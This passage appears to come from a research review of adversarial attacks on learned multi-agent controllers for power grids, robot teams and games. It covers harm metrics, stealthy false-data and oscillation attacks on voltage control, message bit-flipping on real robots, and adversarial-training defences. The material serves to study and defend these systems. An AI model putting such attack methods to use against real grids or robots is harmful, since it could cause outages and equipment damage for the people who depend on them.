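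A simulation's time step and duration limit which failures it can show. Wang and colleagues use three-minute time steps, which suit slow changes in sunshine and demand but not a generator that trips within two seconds. Shereen and colleagues' microgrid simulations use much shorter steps, but each episode lasts only 1.2 seconds, so they can't show a generator that takes two seconds to trip either.

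*Probability of failure* is the natural measure when the same attack sometimes succeeds and sometimes doesn't, because an average deviation can be misleading. Suppose attack C causes a deviation of 0.04 in every run, while attack D causes 0.01 in nine runs out of ten and 0.25 in the tenth. C has the higher average, 0.04 against 0.034, but only D ever causes a generator to trip. Estimating the probability of failure takes many runs, however. If an attack causes no failure in 50 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

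*Irreversible loss* is damage that controllers can't undo. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which was not an attack, shows why it needs its own measure. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel found that many factors had combined, including oscillations and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. These factors made voltage rise quickly, and generators disconnected one after another.

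According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in both countries. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A test that counted only the time outside voltage limits during the cascade would have given a score of about 90 seconds, one-fortieth of the score for a single bus at 1.06 per unit for an hour.

Lost supply gives a better comparison. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts, which would amount to about 410 gigawatt-hours if none of it had been restored for the full 16 hours. The actual figure must be lower because supply returns in stages. A simulation that stops when the grid collapses has to add an estimate of the outage that would follow. Otherwise, an early collapse can look less harmful than a long period of poor voltage.

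### Road traffic and robot teams

The same steps work for other systems. The voltage limits in this table come from the IEEE standard, and the other figures are only illustrative:

| Step | Voltage control | Road traffic | Two robots carrying a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | A generator trips | Two cars collide | The load slides off |
| Quantity | Highest phase voltage at the generator | Distance between the cars | Tilt of the tray |
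| Threshold and duration | Above 1.10 for 2 s | Zero, at any moment | Above 15 degrees for 0.5 s |
| Combination | Number of generators lost | Collisions per 1,000 crossings | Share of deliveries that fail |
| Attacker's limits | One voltage sensor, error up to 0.01 | One car's position, error up to 1 m | One robot's height sensor, error up to 2 cm |

Collisions are rare in traffic, so engineers also use the *time to collision*, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If two cars are 15 metres apart and the gap is shrinking by 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. The shortest time to collision during a run shows how close an attack came to causing an accident.

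Counting collisions also ignores their severity, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour has 25 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 10. It also misses attacks that cause delay without collisions, as an attack could do by making every car stop. Combining collisions and delay into one measure requires deciding how many hours of delay are as bad as one crash, so reporting them separately is usually clearer.

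In a team of robots, harm often depends on a relation between the robots, as with the tray. In other cases, a single robot's state is enough to define harm. For example, Pham and colleagues used a torso height of zero as a failure state. But a low torso is only a sign of a fall. If the robot can crouch, a threshold on height alone would count a deliberate crouch as a failure, so the measure should also require that the robot stays down or can't continue its task.

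### The case for team reward

Measuring harm by team reward has real advantages, despite the problems in the four-bus example. Every team trained by reinforcement learning has a reward, so a tester can apply the same attack to a power grid, a road junction and a football game without learning what failure means in each. Researchers who use the same task and reward can also compare their results directly, which may not be possible if each group defines its own voltage measure.

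A reward also covers many aspects of performance. A tester who checks only for voltage violations will miss an attack that doubles the energy lost in the cables. An attack on reward may find this failure even if the tester did not anticipate it, provided the reward includes energy losses. A reward usually changes a little at every step, so the attacker's search can make progress long before anything breaks.

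Comparing reward losses across studies has limits because a loss of ten points means something different in each task. Even within one task, a larger loss of reward does not necessarily mean a worse result, as Lin and colleagues' StarCraft II experiments showed.

### The case against team reward

Engineers design rewards to make learning work, and quite different rewards can serve the same purpose. Wang and colleagues trained seven algorithms with three voltage penalties, all meant to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05. One penalty grows in proportion to the deviation from 1.00, another grows with its square, and the third is bowl-shaped, gentle near 1.00 and steep outside the limits. In the two smaller of the three simulated networks, the proportional penalty kept voltages within limits most often and the squared penalty least often. In the largest, the squared penalty did best.

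The choice of penalty matters for evaluating attacks as well as for training. Attack A is worse than attack B under the proportional penalty, with an average deviation of 0.03 against 0.02, but B is worse under the squared penalty. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same attacks on the same grid, only because the team's designers had picked different training penalties.

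Averaging over many places also hides local failures. The reward in this study is

$$r = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} l_v(v_i) - \alpha\, \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{k \in I} |q_k|,$$

where $V$ is the set of buses, $l_v$ is the voltage penalty, $q_k$ is the reactive power of solar inverter $k$, $I$ is the set of inverters and $\alpha = 0.1$. With the proportional penalty, raising one of four buses by 0.08 lowers the reward by 0.02. In the largest network, which has 322 buses, it lowers the reward by about 0.00025. Raising all 322 by a harmless 0.03 lowers the reward about 120 times as much.

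The second term can even cancel out the effect of a violation on the reward. Suppose the inverters normally absorb reactive power to hold the voltage down, and an attack makes them absorb 0.2 units less on average, which raises the team's reward by 0.02. If the voltage at one of four buses then rises from 1.00 to 1.08, the voltage penalty lowers the reward by the same 0.02. The reward is unchanged even though that bus is well outside its limits. This also happened in the results of Zhu and colleagues, where several attacks raised safety cost without lowering the reward.

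Designers could make reward and harm agree by adding a large enough penalty for every violation, but such a reward may be harder to learn from. Wang and colleagues describe the voltage limit as difficult to handle in training, so they replaced it with a smooth penalty. An attacker or tester can avoid this difficulty when reporting the damage, because a finished simulation shows exactly which limits the voltages crossed. For physical systems, loss of reward is therefore useful as an additional result, but it shouldn't be the only one.

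### A separate safety cost

Safe reinforcement learning offers a middle course. In addition to the reward, each agent $i$ has a cost $C^i$ that measures violations at every step, and training must keep its expected total below a limit $c^i$:

$$J_C^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le c^i$$

The cost keeps much of a reward's generality. It is one number per step, a critic can learn to predict it, and the same attack works on any task with a cost. Unlike with a reward, good performance elsewhere can't make up for a violation. On the four-bus grid, a cost that counts buses outside the limits is 0 under A and 1 under B.

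Zhu and colleagues add up the agents' costs and define the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; J_C(\tilde{\pi}_\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\tilde{\pi}_\delta) \ge J_R(\pi) - \eta_R,$$

together with limits on the perturbation and on the number of compromised agents. $J_R$ is the expected reward, $\tilde{\pi}_\delta$ is the attacked team's policy, and $\eta_R$ is the loss of reward that the operator would tolerate without becoming suspicious. The reward here describes how visible the attack is, while the cost describes the harm. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues set $\eta_R$ to zero and count an attack as stealthy only if the average reward does not fall.

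This approach is only as good as its constraints. If the designers of the four-bus grid had limited the *average* voltage to 1.05, neither attack would have any cost, since the averages are 1.03 and 1.02. In the robot-hand task, the cost depends only on the range of a single finger, so an attack could make the hands drop the object they hold without raising the cost.

Adding up the agents' costs shares a problem with summed deviation. If two agents each have a limit of 10, costs of 9 and 9 break neither limit but have a higher total than costs of 15 and 0, which break one. Zhu and colleagues also call an attack effective if it raises the total cost by any amount, so one of their attacks counts as effective for raising the cost of a MAPPO-Lag team from 0 to 0.5 per episode. An engineer who knows the hand would have to judge whether so small an increase would damage a finger.

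The discount factor can also distort the measure of harm, because it gives a late collision less weight than an early one. This may be acceptable in training, but a late collision harms its victims just as much. Reported results should therefore use undiscounted costs, as Zhu and colleagues' tables do.

### Searching for rare failures

Harm should be reported with a physical measure, but such a measure is often a bad objective to optimise. For example, an objective might be 1 if a bus voltage exceeds 1.10 per unit and 0 otherwise. Raising the voltage from 1.00 to 1.09 then leaves the score at 0. Small changes to the attack almost never change the score, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

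Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. If random interference causes a failure in one episode out of 10,000, an attacker that trains for 20,000 episodes, the number Shereen and colleagues used, will have only about two failures to learn from at first.

The usual remedy is a smooth *proxy*, a substitute score that rises as the system approaches the failure. In traffic this could be the closeness of two cars, and for the tray its angle. For voltages, a good choice is a smooth version of the maximum:

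$$\tilde{F} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta d_i}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the proxy gets closer to the largest deviation. At $\beta = 10$, attack A scores 0.169 and attack B 0.165, so the proxy still ranks the attack that breaks no limit slightly higher. At $\beta = 100$, the scores are 0.044 and 0.080, and B is clearly ahead. But a very large $\beta$ makes the search follow only the bus that is currently worst, even if another would be easier to push over the limit, so it is sensible to try several values.

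The attacker then runs the search on the proxy, keeps several of the best attacks and runs them again in new episodes. The attacker should rank these attacks by the physical measure, such as the number of generators that trip. The new episodes matter because an attack may have scored well in the search partly by luck.

Shereen and colleagues train their attacker to minimise the sum of the generators' rewards, but judge the finished attacks by the largest voltage deviation. These measures don't fully match, because minimising the summed reward can favour a small shift at all generators over a large one at a single generator. An attacker trained directly to maximise the largest deviation might therefore have caused a larger one than they report.

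This caution applies to every proxy. Any failure the search finds is real, at least in the simulator, even if the proxy is crude. If the search finds none, the system may be robust, or the proxy may have misdirected the attacker.

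## What have attacks on power grids and robots shown?

Most of the evidence on physical systems comes from simulated power grids, and a few researchers have also tested attacks on small robots. Shereen and colleagues say their study is the first to examine how false data affect a team of learned agents that controls the voltage in a microgrid.

### Four generators and a trained attacker

A microgrid that runs independently of the main grid has to hold its own voltage. Each generator first reacts through *droop control*, which lowers its target voltage $v^*$ as it supplies more reactive power $Q$:

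$$v^* = V - nQ$$

Here $V$ is a set point and $n$ is a fixed coefficient. Droop steadies the grid but leaves the voltage away from its nominal value. A second layer, *secondary control*, adjusts $V$ to bring the voltage back.

In the study, each generator has one agent, which chooses $V$ every 5 milliseconds. The agent observes the current voltage and frequency at its own generator and their values one step earlier. A conventional controller regulates the frequency, so the results concern voltage control only. Shereen and colleagues trained one team with PPO and another with A2C, a related method that also uses a critic.

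The study compared these teams with two model-based controllers. The first adjusts each set point until the generator's reading agrees with the nominal voltage and with its neighbours' readings. The second is a robust version designed to discard extreme readings from neighbours, but the microgrid had too few communication links for this, so it relied on each generator's own readings.

The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit, or 38 volts on this 380-volt grid, and each frequency reading by up to 0.6 hertz. It has access to the grid's layout and electrical parameters and to both the true and the false readings. It trains in a simulator for 20,000 episodes, and its reward is the negative sum of all the generators' rewards. Shereen and colleagues judged the attacks by the largest voltage deviation, averaged over 50 simulated episodes.

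They also applied each attack to the controllers it had not trained on. The table gives the deviation per unit when the attacker could falsify readings at all four generators:

| Attack trained on | Model-based | Robust model-based | PPO team | A2C team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.089 |
| Robust model-based | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| PPO team | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
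| A2C team | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.068 |

When each attack was trained against the controller it targeted, the two learned teams deviated by 0.048 and 0.068, compared with 0.166 for the model-based controller and 0.133 for its robust version. Shereen and colleagues conclude that learned controllers are more resilient than model-based ones.

### Attacks trained on the wrong controller did more harm

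The attack trained on the model-based controller, however, did more harm to each learned team than the attack trained on that team. It raised the deviation by 38 per cent for the PPO team, from 0.048 to 0.066, and by 31 per cent for the A2C team, from 0.068 to 0.089. The attack trained on the A2C team also harmed the PPO team more than the attack trained on the PPO team did. Shereen and colleagues call their trained attacks "optimal", but the attacks trained on the learned teams were not optimal by the paper's own measure of harm.

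The difference could matter in practice because, for a generator that should run at 1.00, a deviation of 0.048 is just inside the limits of 0.95 and 1.05, while 0.066 is outside. So a tester who trained an attack only on the PPO team could have concluded that the voltage usually stayed within limits under attack.

Shereen and colleagues attribute the result to randomness, because the learned controllers respond less predictably than the model-based ones and are therefore harder for an attacker to learn from. Another possible explanation is the attacker's reward, which jumps by about 20 for each generator whose voltage leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The model-based controller's largest deviation averaged 0.166, so its voltages probably left that range in some episodes, which would have given its attacker a strong signal to learn from. This probably happened much less often with the learned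 controllers.

A third possibility is that the attacks trained on a summed reward, while the table reports the largest deviation. Comparing the attackers' own rewards across the same 16 combinations would show whether the search or the objective was at fault.

Every attack in the table still moved both learned teams less than either model-based controller, but the margin is smaller. Under the worst attack found for each, the model-based controller deviated 2.6 times as much as the PPO team, not 3.5 times. Training an attack directly on the model-based controller gave a result within 0.003 of the worst one found for it, while training directly on the learned teams fell about a quarter short of the worst found for them. The worst possible attack on the learned teams may therefore be much stronger than any in the table.

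The result also undermines a second argument that learned controllers are resilient, which is that attacks on them take longer to train. An attacker can save that time by training on a model-based controller instead, and the resulting attack will do more harm than one trained on the learned controller.

### A weak response can look like resilience

The largest deviation grew roughly in proportion to the voltage budget. Each additional unit of false reading added more than one unit of deviation for the model-based controllers and less than one for the learned teams.

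This difference may come from how the controllers use their readings rather than from learning itself. The model-based controllers keep moving the set point until the reading is on target, so if a voltage reading is constantly 0.1 too high, they lower the true voltage until it is 0.1 too low. A learned policy in this study instead chooses its set point directly from the latest two readings.

Suppose such a policy lowers the set point by $k$ for each unit of deviation it reads. An unusual load has lowered the voltage by $s$, and the attacker adds an error $e$ to the reading. The true deviation $x$ then settles where

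$$x = -s - k(x + e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = -\frac{s + ke}{1+k}.$$

At $k = 1$, half of the false error enters the voltage, so an error of $e = 0.1$ shifts it by 0.05, close to the 0.048 of the PPO team. But this policy also corrects only half of the voltage drop that the load caused. In general, the policy corrects a fraction $k/(1+k)$ of a real deviation and adopts the same fraction of a false one. A controller that ignored its readings would be immune to the attack but could not correct the voltage when loads change.

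The real policies are more complicated than this rule and can build the usual voltage drop into their set points in advance. But a fair comparison still has to include how well each controller corrects real load changes, as well as how little it moves under attack.

Sharing data explains another part of the gap. The robust model-based controller, which did not use its neighbours' readings, deviated by 0.133 instead of 0.166. This 0.033 reduction is more than a quarter of the gap between the model-based controller and the PPO team.

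Shereen and colleagues also report that random false readings did more damage to the model-based controller than the trained attacks did to the learned teams. However, their random errors ranged from zero to the maximum rather than being centred on zero, so each voltage reading was too high by 0.05 on average. This average error alone would make a controller that fully follows its readings shift the voltage by 0.05, about as much as the PPO team shifted it under its own trained attack.

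### Why two generators were almost enough

In almost all the cases that Shereen and colleagues tested, falsifying the readings of two generators did nearly as much harm as falsifying all four. They see this as a warning that an attacker with limited access can still do serious damage.

Part of this flattening may come from how harm is measured. Suppose attacks on different generators do not interact, and each raises the voltage at its own generator by 0.05. The largest deviation is 0.05 whether the attacker reaches one generator or four, while the summed deviation grows from 0.05 to 0.20. Attacking two generators may therefore cause the same worst local voltage as attacking four, but affect fewer customers.

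The flattening curve is consistent with the upper bound of Zhu and colleagues, which is quadratic in the number of compromised agents. The bound quadruples when that number rises from two to four, but the actual harm need not rise with it. The two results also concern different quantities, one a predicted safety cost and the other the largest voltage deviation.

The bound is linear in the budget $\epsilon$, but it applies to a single attacked step. The microgrid attacker acts throughout the episode, so the near-linear growth with the budget does not confirm the bound either. For continuous attacks, Zhu and colleagues derive a second bound with an additional term in $m^3\epsilon^2$, where $m$ is the number of compromised agents. This second bound rises faster than linearly with the budget.

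Their own attacks also did not get steadily stronger as the budget grew. In the robot-hand task with two or three compromised agents, the attacks were strongest at a budget of around 0.06. A larger budget still permits the smaller changes, so the limit must come from the search or the critic that guides it.

### When benign controllers amplify the attack

In the microgrid, the attacker deceives the controllers with false readings. Another kind of attacker doesn't need false data, because the benign controllers can make the attack worse just by responding correctly to true readings.

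Suppose a compromised device can add or remove one unit of reactive power, and benign devices correct the voltage after a short delay. The last column is the total effect on the voltage, in the same units:

| Moment | Compromised device | Benign devices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Benign devices respond | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Attacker reverses | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign devices respond | −1 | +1 | 0 |
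| Attacker reverses again | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Ju and Lin found that an oscillating attacker can cause a disturbance nearly twice its own capacity. The benign devices fully cancel each push, but when the attacker reverses, their correction from the previous phase points the same way as the new push, and the disturbance doubles.

A constant push would have less effect here because the benign devices would soon cancel it out, though the constant error had more effect in the earlier battery example.

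The example also shows a limit of attacks that anticipate compensation one step at a time, such as Zhu and colleagues' MinMax Attack. The benign agents' response helps at any single step and becomes harmful only when the attacker reverses, so an attacker has to plan over several steps to exploit it.

Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, tested this attack in a simulated medium-voltage network. ("DERs" are distributed energy resources, such as solar plants.) The attacker controlled solar plants at three buses. At six other buses, ordinary controllers adjusted their reactive power $q$ by a fixed rule:

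$$q(t+1) = \big[q(t) - D\,(V(t) - 1)\big]^+$$

Here $V(t)$ is the local voltage, $D$ is a step size, and the brackets with the plus sign keep the result within the device's range. The attacker learns but these controllers do not, so the study does not test a learned defence.

Veith and colleagues first kept the sunshine constant and left out ordinary consumers. The attacker switched between full injection and full absorption, pausing for 25 steps between switches. The benign controllers followed, and the second voltage peak was higher than the first, as in the example.

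Veith and colleagues next added recorded weather and consumer demand. They had expected the activity of a live grid to foil the simple attack, but in simulated July the voltage exceeded 1.25 per unit, and after two or three oscillations the power-flow calculation no longer found a solution. They explain that each controller sets its reactive power as a share of the inverter's maximum at that moment, so in strong sunshine the same correction moves more reactive power and overshoots. Changes in demand can strengthen or weaken the attack, depending on whether they push the voltage in the same direction as the attack does.

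In the third experiment, the attacker had to learn. It saw only the voltages at its own buses and knew neither the layout of the grid nor the rule that the benign controllers used. With $\bar v$ as the average voltage at its buses, its objective was in effect

$$p = 2\left[1.2 - 2.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar v - 1)^2}{2 \cdot 0.05^2}\right)\right].$$

The score is −2.6 at the nominal voltage, crosses zero at a deviation of about 0.06, and cannot exceed 2.4. The attacker learned to alternate without a direct reward for doing so.

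This objective captures only part of the harm it is supposed to represent. If the attacker's three buses were at 1.10, 1.00 and 0.90, their average would be 1.00 and the attacker would get the worst possible score, even though two buses were far outside their limits. The objective also hardly distinguishes between severe violations, since an average of 1.15 already scores 2.34. In the experiment, the voltage oscillated entirely above the normal range. Veith and colleagues explain that this grid tended towards high voltage and that the attacker did not find sufficiently low voltages while exploring.

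The learned attack is reportedly far more effective than the fixed one because it switches faster and adapts to the controllers' step size. But the fixed attacker had to wait 25 steps between switches and the learned one did not, so a fixed attack with a better interval might have done as well.

Veith and colleagues rate the threat to real grids as low. They made the solar plants very large to show the effect quickly, and their simulation left out inertia and the connection rules that limit rapid voltage changes. They write that a grid operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation under those rules.

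### The grid studies of 2026

Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, study the same kind of control as Shereen and colleagues, but on a larger simulated microgrid with 14 buses and six generating devices. They define their two attacks by where the attacker intervenes rather than by a quantity to maximise. One attack falsifies the measurements, and the other changes the voltage set points that the devices receive. Both disrupted the agents' coordination and destabilised a team that worked well under normal conditions.

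Instability is much worse than the deviations of less than 0.09 that Shereen and colleagues found for their learned teams. Differences between the systems could explain this. Taher and Sarwat's agents depend on shared measurements and communication, whereas Shereen and colleagues' agents use only their own readings. Controlling a set point directly also gives an attacker more power than falsifying a reading. Together, the two studies show that knowing a voltage controller is learned is not enough to judge whether it is resilient.

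Attackers have other goals in dispatch, the scheduling of devices across a distribution network. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tan and colleagues attack a single agent by maximising the deviation of its policy, and attack the whole team by pushing all the agents' actions in a common direction. In simulated cases from 2026, even small perturbations considerably increased power losses and caused overvoltage. The attacks did more harm than noise or the fast gradient sign method.

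A common direction prevents the cancellation that can occur when each agent deviates as far as it can. It also suits these two kinds of harm, because the effects of several devices' reactive power on voltage add up, and losses in a cable grow with the square of the current. If two devices each send one unit of extra current through an otherwise idle cable, the loss is four times that of one device. But a common direction would be a poor choice where the harm depends on a difference between the agents' actions, as with the robots' tray.

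An attack on one part of a grid can also spread through the physical connections. Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) simulated this in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, on a standard 39-bus grid with learned load-frequency control (LFC), which adjusts generation to follow demand. The grid has three areas, with one agent for each. An agent's observation includes its area's frequency deviation, the power the area exchanges with its neighbours, and a running total of past control errors.

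Dini and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the first area's frequency and exchange readings, without optimising an attack objective. Frequency control in that area deteriorated severely, and the other two areas were also affected, although the attacker had not changed their readings. The disturbance continued for several seconds after the attack ended at 60 seconds, because the running total still contained the earlier errors.

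This random noise is probably far from the worst attack of its size. Suppose a controller calculates its running total from the false readings and adds a new one every 0.1 seconds. After 60 seconds, independent random errors of typical size 0.02 would shift the total by about 0.05, because most of them cancel out. A constant error of 0.02 would shift it by 1.2. So although the test shows that disturbances can spread between areas, it can't show how large they could become.

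### False messages between real robots

None of these grid experiments used physical equipment. Tests on real robots are also rare. In one by Li and colleagues, a compromised robot lured a benign one away from its group, but the test used only ten small robots.

Wu, Ye and colleagues, in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, tested an attack on messages in the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can run their programs remotely on small wheeled robots. They used three tasks:

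- Two capture robots have to catch a moving prey that they can't see. Three observers send them messages.
- Four pursuers see the prey only at short range and have to tell one another where it is.
- A speaker tells a listener which of three coloured goals to drive to.

Each message has 16 bits, and the attacker can flip any of them. The attacker has recordings of the robots' observations, messages and actions, but no access to their policies or rewards, and it doesn't practise on the robots.

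The attacker first trains a surrogate policy $\hat\pi_j$ to imitate each robot $j$. It then defines its own reward as

$$R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \log \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid o_j, m_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of robots and $a_j$, $o_j$ and $m_j$ are the action, observation and incoming messages of robot $j$. An action with a probability of 90 per cent adds about 0.1 to the sum before averaging, and an action with a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6. A critic learns to predict the discounted total of this reward. Finally, the attacker trains a policy that flips bits to raise the critic's prediction, with a penalty for each flip. The surrogates predict how the robots will react to the altered messages.

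The objective is thus a form of action deviation, extended over future steps. Wu and colleagues measured harm in two other ways, using a reward that is higher when the robots are close to their targets and the number of contacts with the targets. They call these contacts "collisions", but a collision is a success in these tasks, so fewer collisions mean more harm. Because the Robotarium forbids real impacts, they calculated the contacts afterwards from the recorded paths, counting one whenever the circles drawn around two robots overlapped.

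The comparison was with random flips of the same number of bits, over three physical episodes per setting:

| Task | Reward, random flips | Reward, attack | Contact, random flips | Contact, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture robots without sight | −0.18 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pursuers with short sight | −0.02 | −0.78 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Speaker and listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

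The second row averages the four pursuers' individual results, because the published summary repeats the first task's attack figures for that row. The contact figures appear to be shares of time, since their published spreads match those of yes-or-no data. If so, the listener was at its goal 34 per cent of the time under random flips and never under the attack.

A deviation objective worked well here because normal behaviour in all three tasks means driving towards a target, so a robot that keeps doing something unusual will rarely arrive. In simulation, the altered messages led the listener to the wrong colour and made pursuers ignore prey that they could see for themselves. In the first task, the attack flipped only 7.5 per cent of the bits, or fewer than four of the 48 that each capture robot receives.

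Wu and colleagues report that, in the physical tests, the attack reduced reward by an average of 201 per cent relative to random flips. Such percentages mean little when rewards are close to zero. In the second task, random flips gave a reward of −0.02, so the same calculation would give a reduction of several thousand per cent. The contact figures are easier to interpret, but the physical comparison has no runs with unaltered messages. It therefore shows that the attack did more harm than random flips on real robots, but not how much it reduced the team's normal performance. With only three episodes per setting, it is also uncertain how much more harm the attack did.

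## How does the chosen objective affect robustness tests and defences?

A robustness test attacks a team before an engineer deploys it. A fragile team can look robust if the attack is weak or has the wrong objective. The test can also make a team look dangerous when it stays within its limits, because an attack can lower the reward without causing physical damage.

Both errors are easy to see in the results of *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026), which studies a single agent rather than a team. Every hour, the agent sets the inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries of a simulated 123-bus grid. The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit and pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value. One version takes a single gradient step, and the other uses 20 rounds of projected gradient descent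 (PGD).

| Agent | Attack | Average reward | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | One step | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Trained against PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 |

The one-step attack lowered the ordinary agent's reward more than PGD did, although PGD caused 81 per cent more violations. Reward can also overstate the danger. In the last row, the defended agent had a lower reward under attack than the ordinary agent had without one, yet it kept every voltage within limits. The reward can fall while the voltages stay safe because it also penalises power losses and equipment switching.

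Testing with only one kind of attack can also rank two teams wrongly. Guo and colleagues tested QMIX and MAPPO in StarCraft II battles with 11 marines on each side. Under false observations, MAPPO won 31 per cent of its games and QMIX won none. When a trained traitor controlled one marine, QMIX won 6 per cent and MAPPO won none. The second difference is only two games out of 32, but a tester who had used only false observations would have been too confident in recommending MAPPO.

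### What a sound test reports

A sound test runs several attack objectives under the same perturbation budget, since otherwise the tester can't tell whether the objective or the budget made one attack stronger. Action deviation, predicted reward, predicted safety cost and a learned long-run attack are a reasonable minimum. The test should also include random noise of the same size, both noise that changes at every step and errors that stay constant, because an attack that does no more damage than noise reveals little about the worst case.

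Besides the reward, the tester should report system-level harm, such as collisions or generators that trip. The tester should also attack each agent alone and several agents together, because the effects of attacking two agents may cancel out or cross a limit that neither would cross alone. The number of episodes needed grows quickly. Ten agents give ten single attacks and 45 pairs, so testing five objectives and three budgets with 50 episodes per combination takes 41,250 episodes.

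The tester also needs evidence that the attack's search has converged. More rounds and random starts should no longer improve the score that the attacker optimises. Increasing the attacker's budget should never reduce the harm. An attack made for another controller should not do more harm than one made for the controller being tested, but this happened in the microgrid.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tested four robots that had to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid while an attacker tried to make each robot's normal action less likely. With a budget of 0.20, a one-step attack reduced the share of robots that reached their goals from 95.8 to 2.5 per cent. PGD with ten rounds and the same budget reduced it only to 72.5 per cent, even in the worst of five random starts. A tester who used only PGD, because it is usually the stronger method, would have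 missed about three quarters of the drop caused by the one-step attack.

PGD's search may have got stuck. Or it may have made the normal actions even less likely than the one-step attack did, but caused less harmful mistakes. For example, the one-step attack might keep a robot making the same wrong move, while PGD's random starts vary the move and let the robot drift back. Publishing the attacker's score next to the robots' success would distinguish these explanations.

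A report on a robustness test should show how much the results vary between separately trained teams, as well as between episodes. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one defence won an average of 51 per cent of games under attack on the map MMM, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over five training runs. Some of those teams were probably robust and others nearly helpless, so an engineer has to test the specific team that will be deployed.

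### Training against attacks

*Adversarial training* exposes a team to attacks while it learns. Ideally, it would solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}}\; V^{\pi,\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is the expected team reward when the agents follow policies $\pi$ and the attacker follows $\nu$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of all permitted attacks. Nobody can search that whole set. In practice, the algorithm generates attacks that score high on one chosen objective, lets the team act under them, and updates the policies to earn more reward in those episodes.

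Adversarial training teaches a team to withstand the attacks that the chosen objective produces. Suppose a generator can rely on its neighbours' voltage readings or on an average of all readings, including its own. If it relies on its neighbours, it loses 1 unit of reward when an attacker falsifies its own reading and 8 when the attacker falsifies theirs. If it uses the average, it loses 2 either way. Training only against attacks on its own reading teaches it to rely on its neighbours, so it loses 8 units when an attacker falsifies their readings.

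A defence can fail even against an attack that has the same objective but uses a different search method. When Chung and Zhang trained their agent against the one-step attack, it had no voltage violations under that attack but 257 under PGD. The agent trained against PGD had no violations under either attack. Its reward without an attack was −6.73, slightly better than the ordinary agent's −7.11, so the defence did not visibly reduce performance in normal operation.

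### WALL: training against coordinated attacks

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* bases its defence, WALL, on its attack, which targets one agent and then the teammates most likely to help it. WALL starts with a QMIX team already trained for one million steps. The team then trains for three million more steps under Wolfpack attacks, updating its values in the usual way.

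The comparison includes five other defences. RANDOM trains against random actions, RARL against one learned attacker and RAP against a pool of learned attackers. ERNIE instead penalises policies that react strongly to small changes. ROMANCE trains against EGA, a varied set of attackers that each strike one agent at a time. The figures are win rates in per cent, averaged over six StarCraft II maps and five training runs:

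| Defence | No attack | Random actions | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QMIX) | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| RANDOM | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL had the best result in every column and lost no performance when there was no attack. It even beat ROMANCE under EGA, the attack that ROMANCE trains against. In one battle, WALL's unattacked units moved back to protect the units under attack, and the team won. However, the 93.4 per cent comes from a test that favoured WALL, because the attackers were newly trained but of the same kind as in training.

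Training with random actions was the second-best defence against Wolfpack, after WALL. It did slightly better than the more elaborate defences against single-agent attackers, so random interference is a useful baseline for defences as well as attacks.

The most damaging attack is not necessarily the best one for training. Teams became more robust when the attack started with a random agent than when it always started with the agent whose loss would hurt most, apparently because they met more varied situations. On the map 8m, attacking three helpers worked best, because with four the team lost too often to learn well.

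### Training against broken interaction

WALL's attack still chooses actions by their value to the team. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead attack the dependence between agents. They split the team into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ and measure their connection by mutual information, the measure that Li and colleagues also started from:

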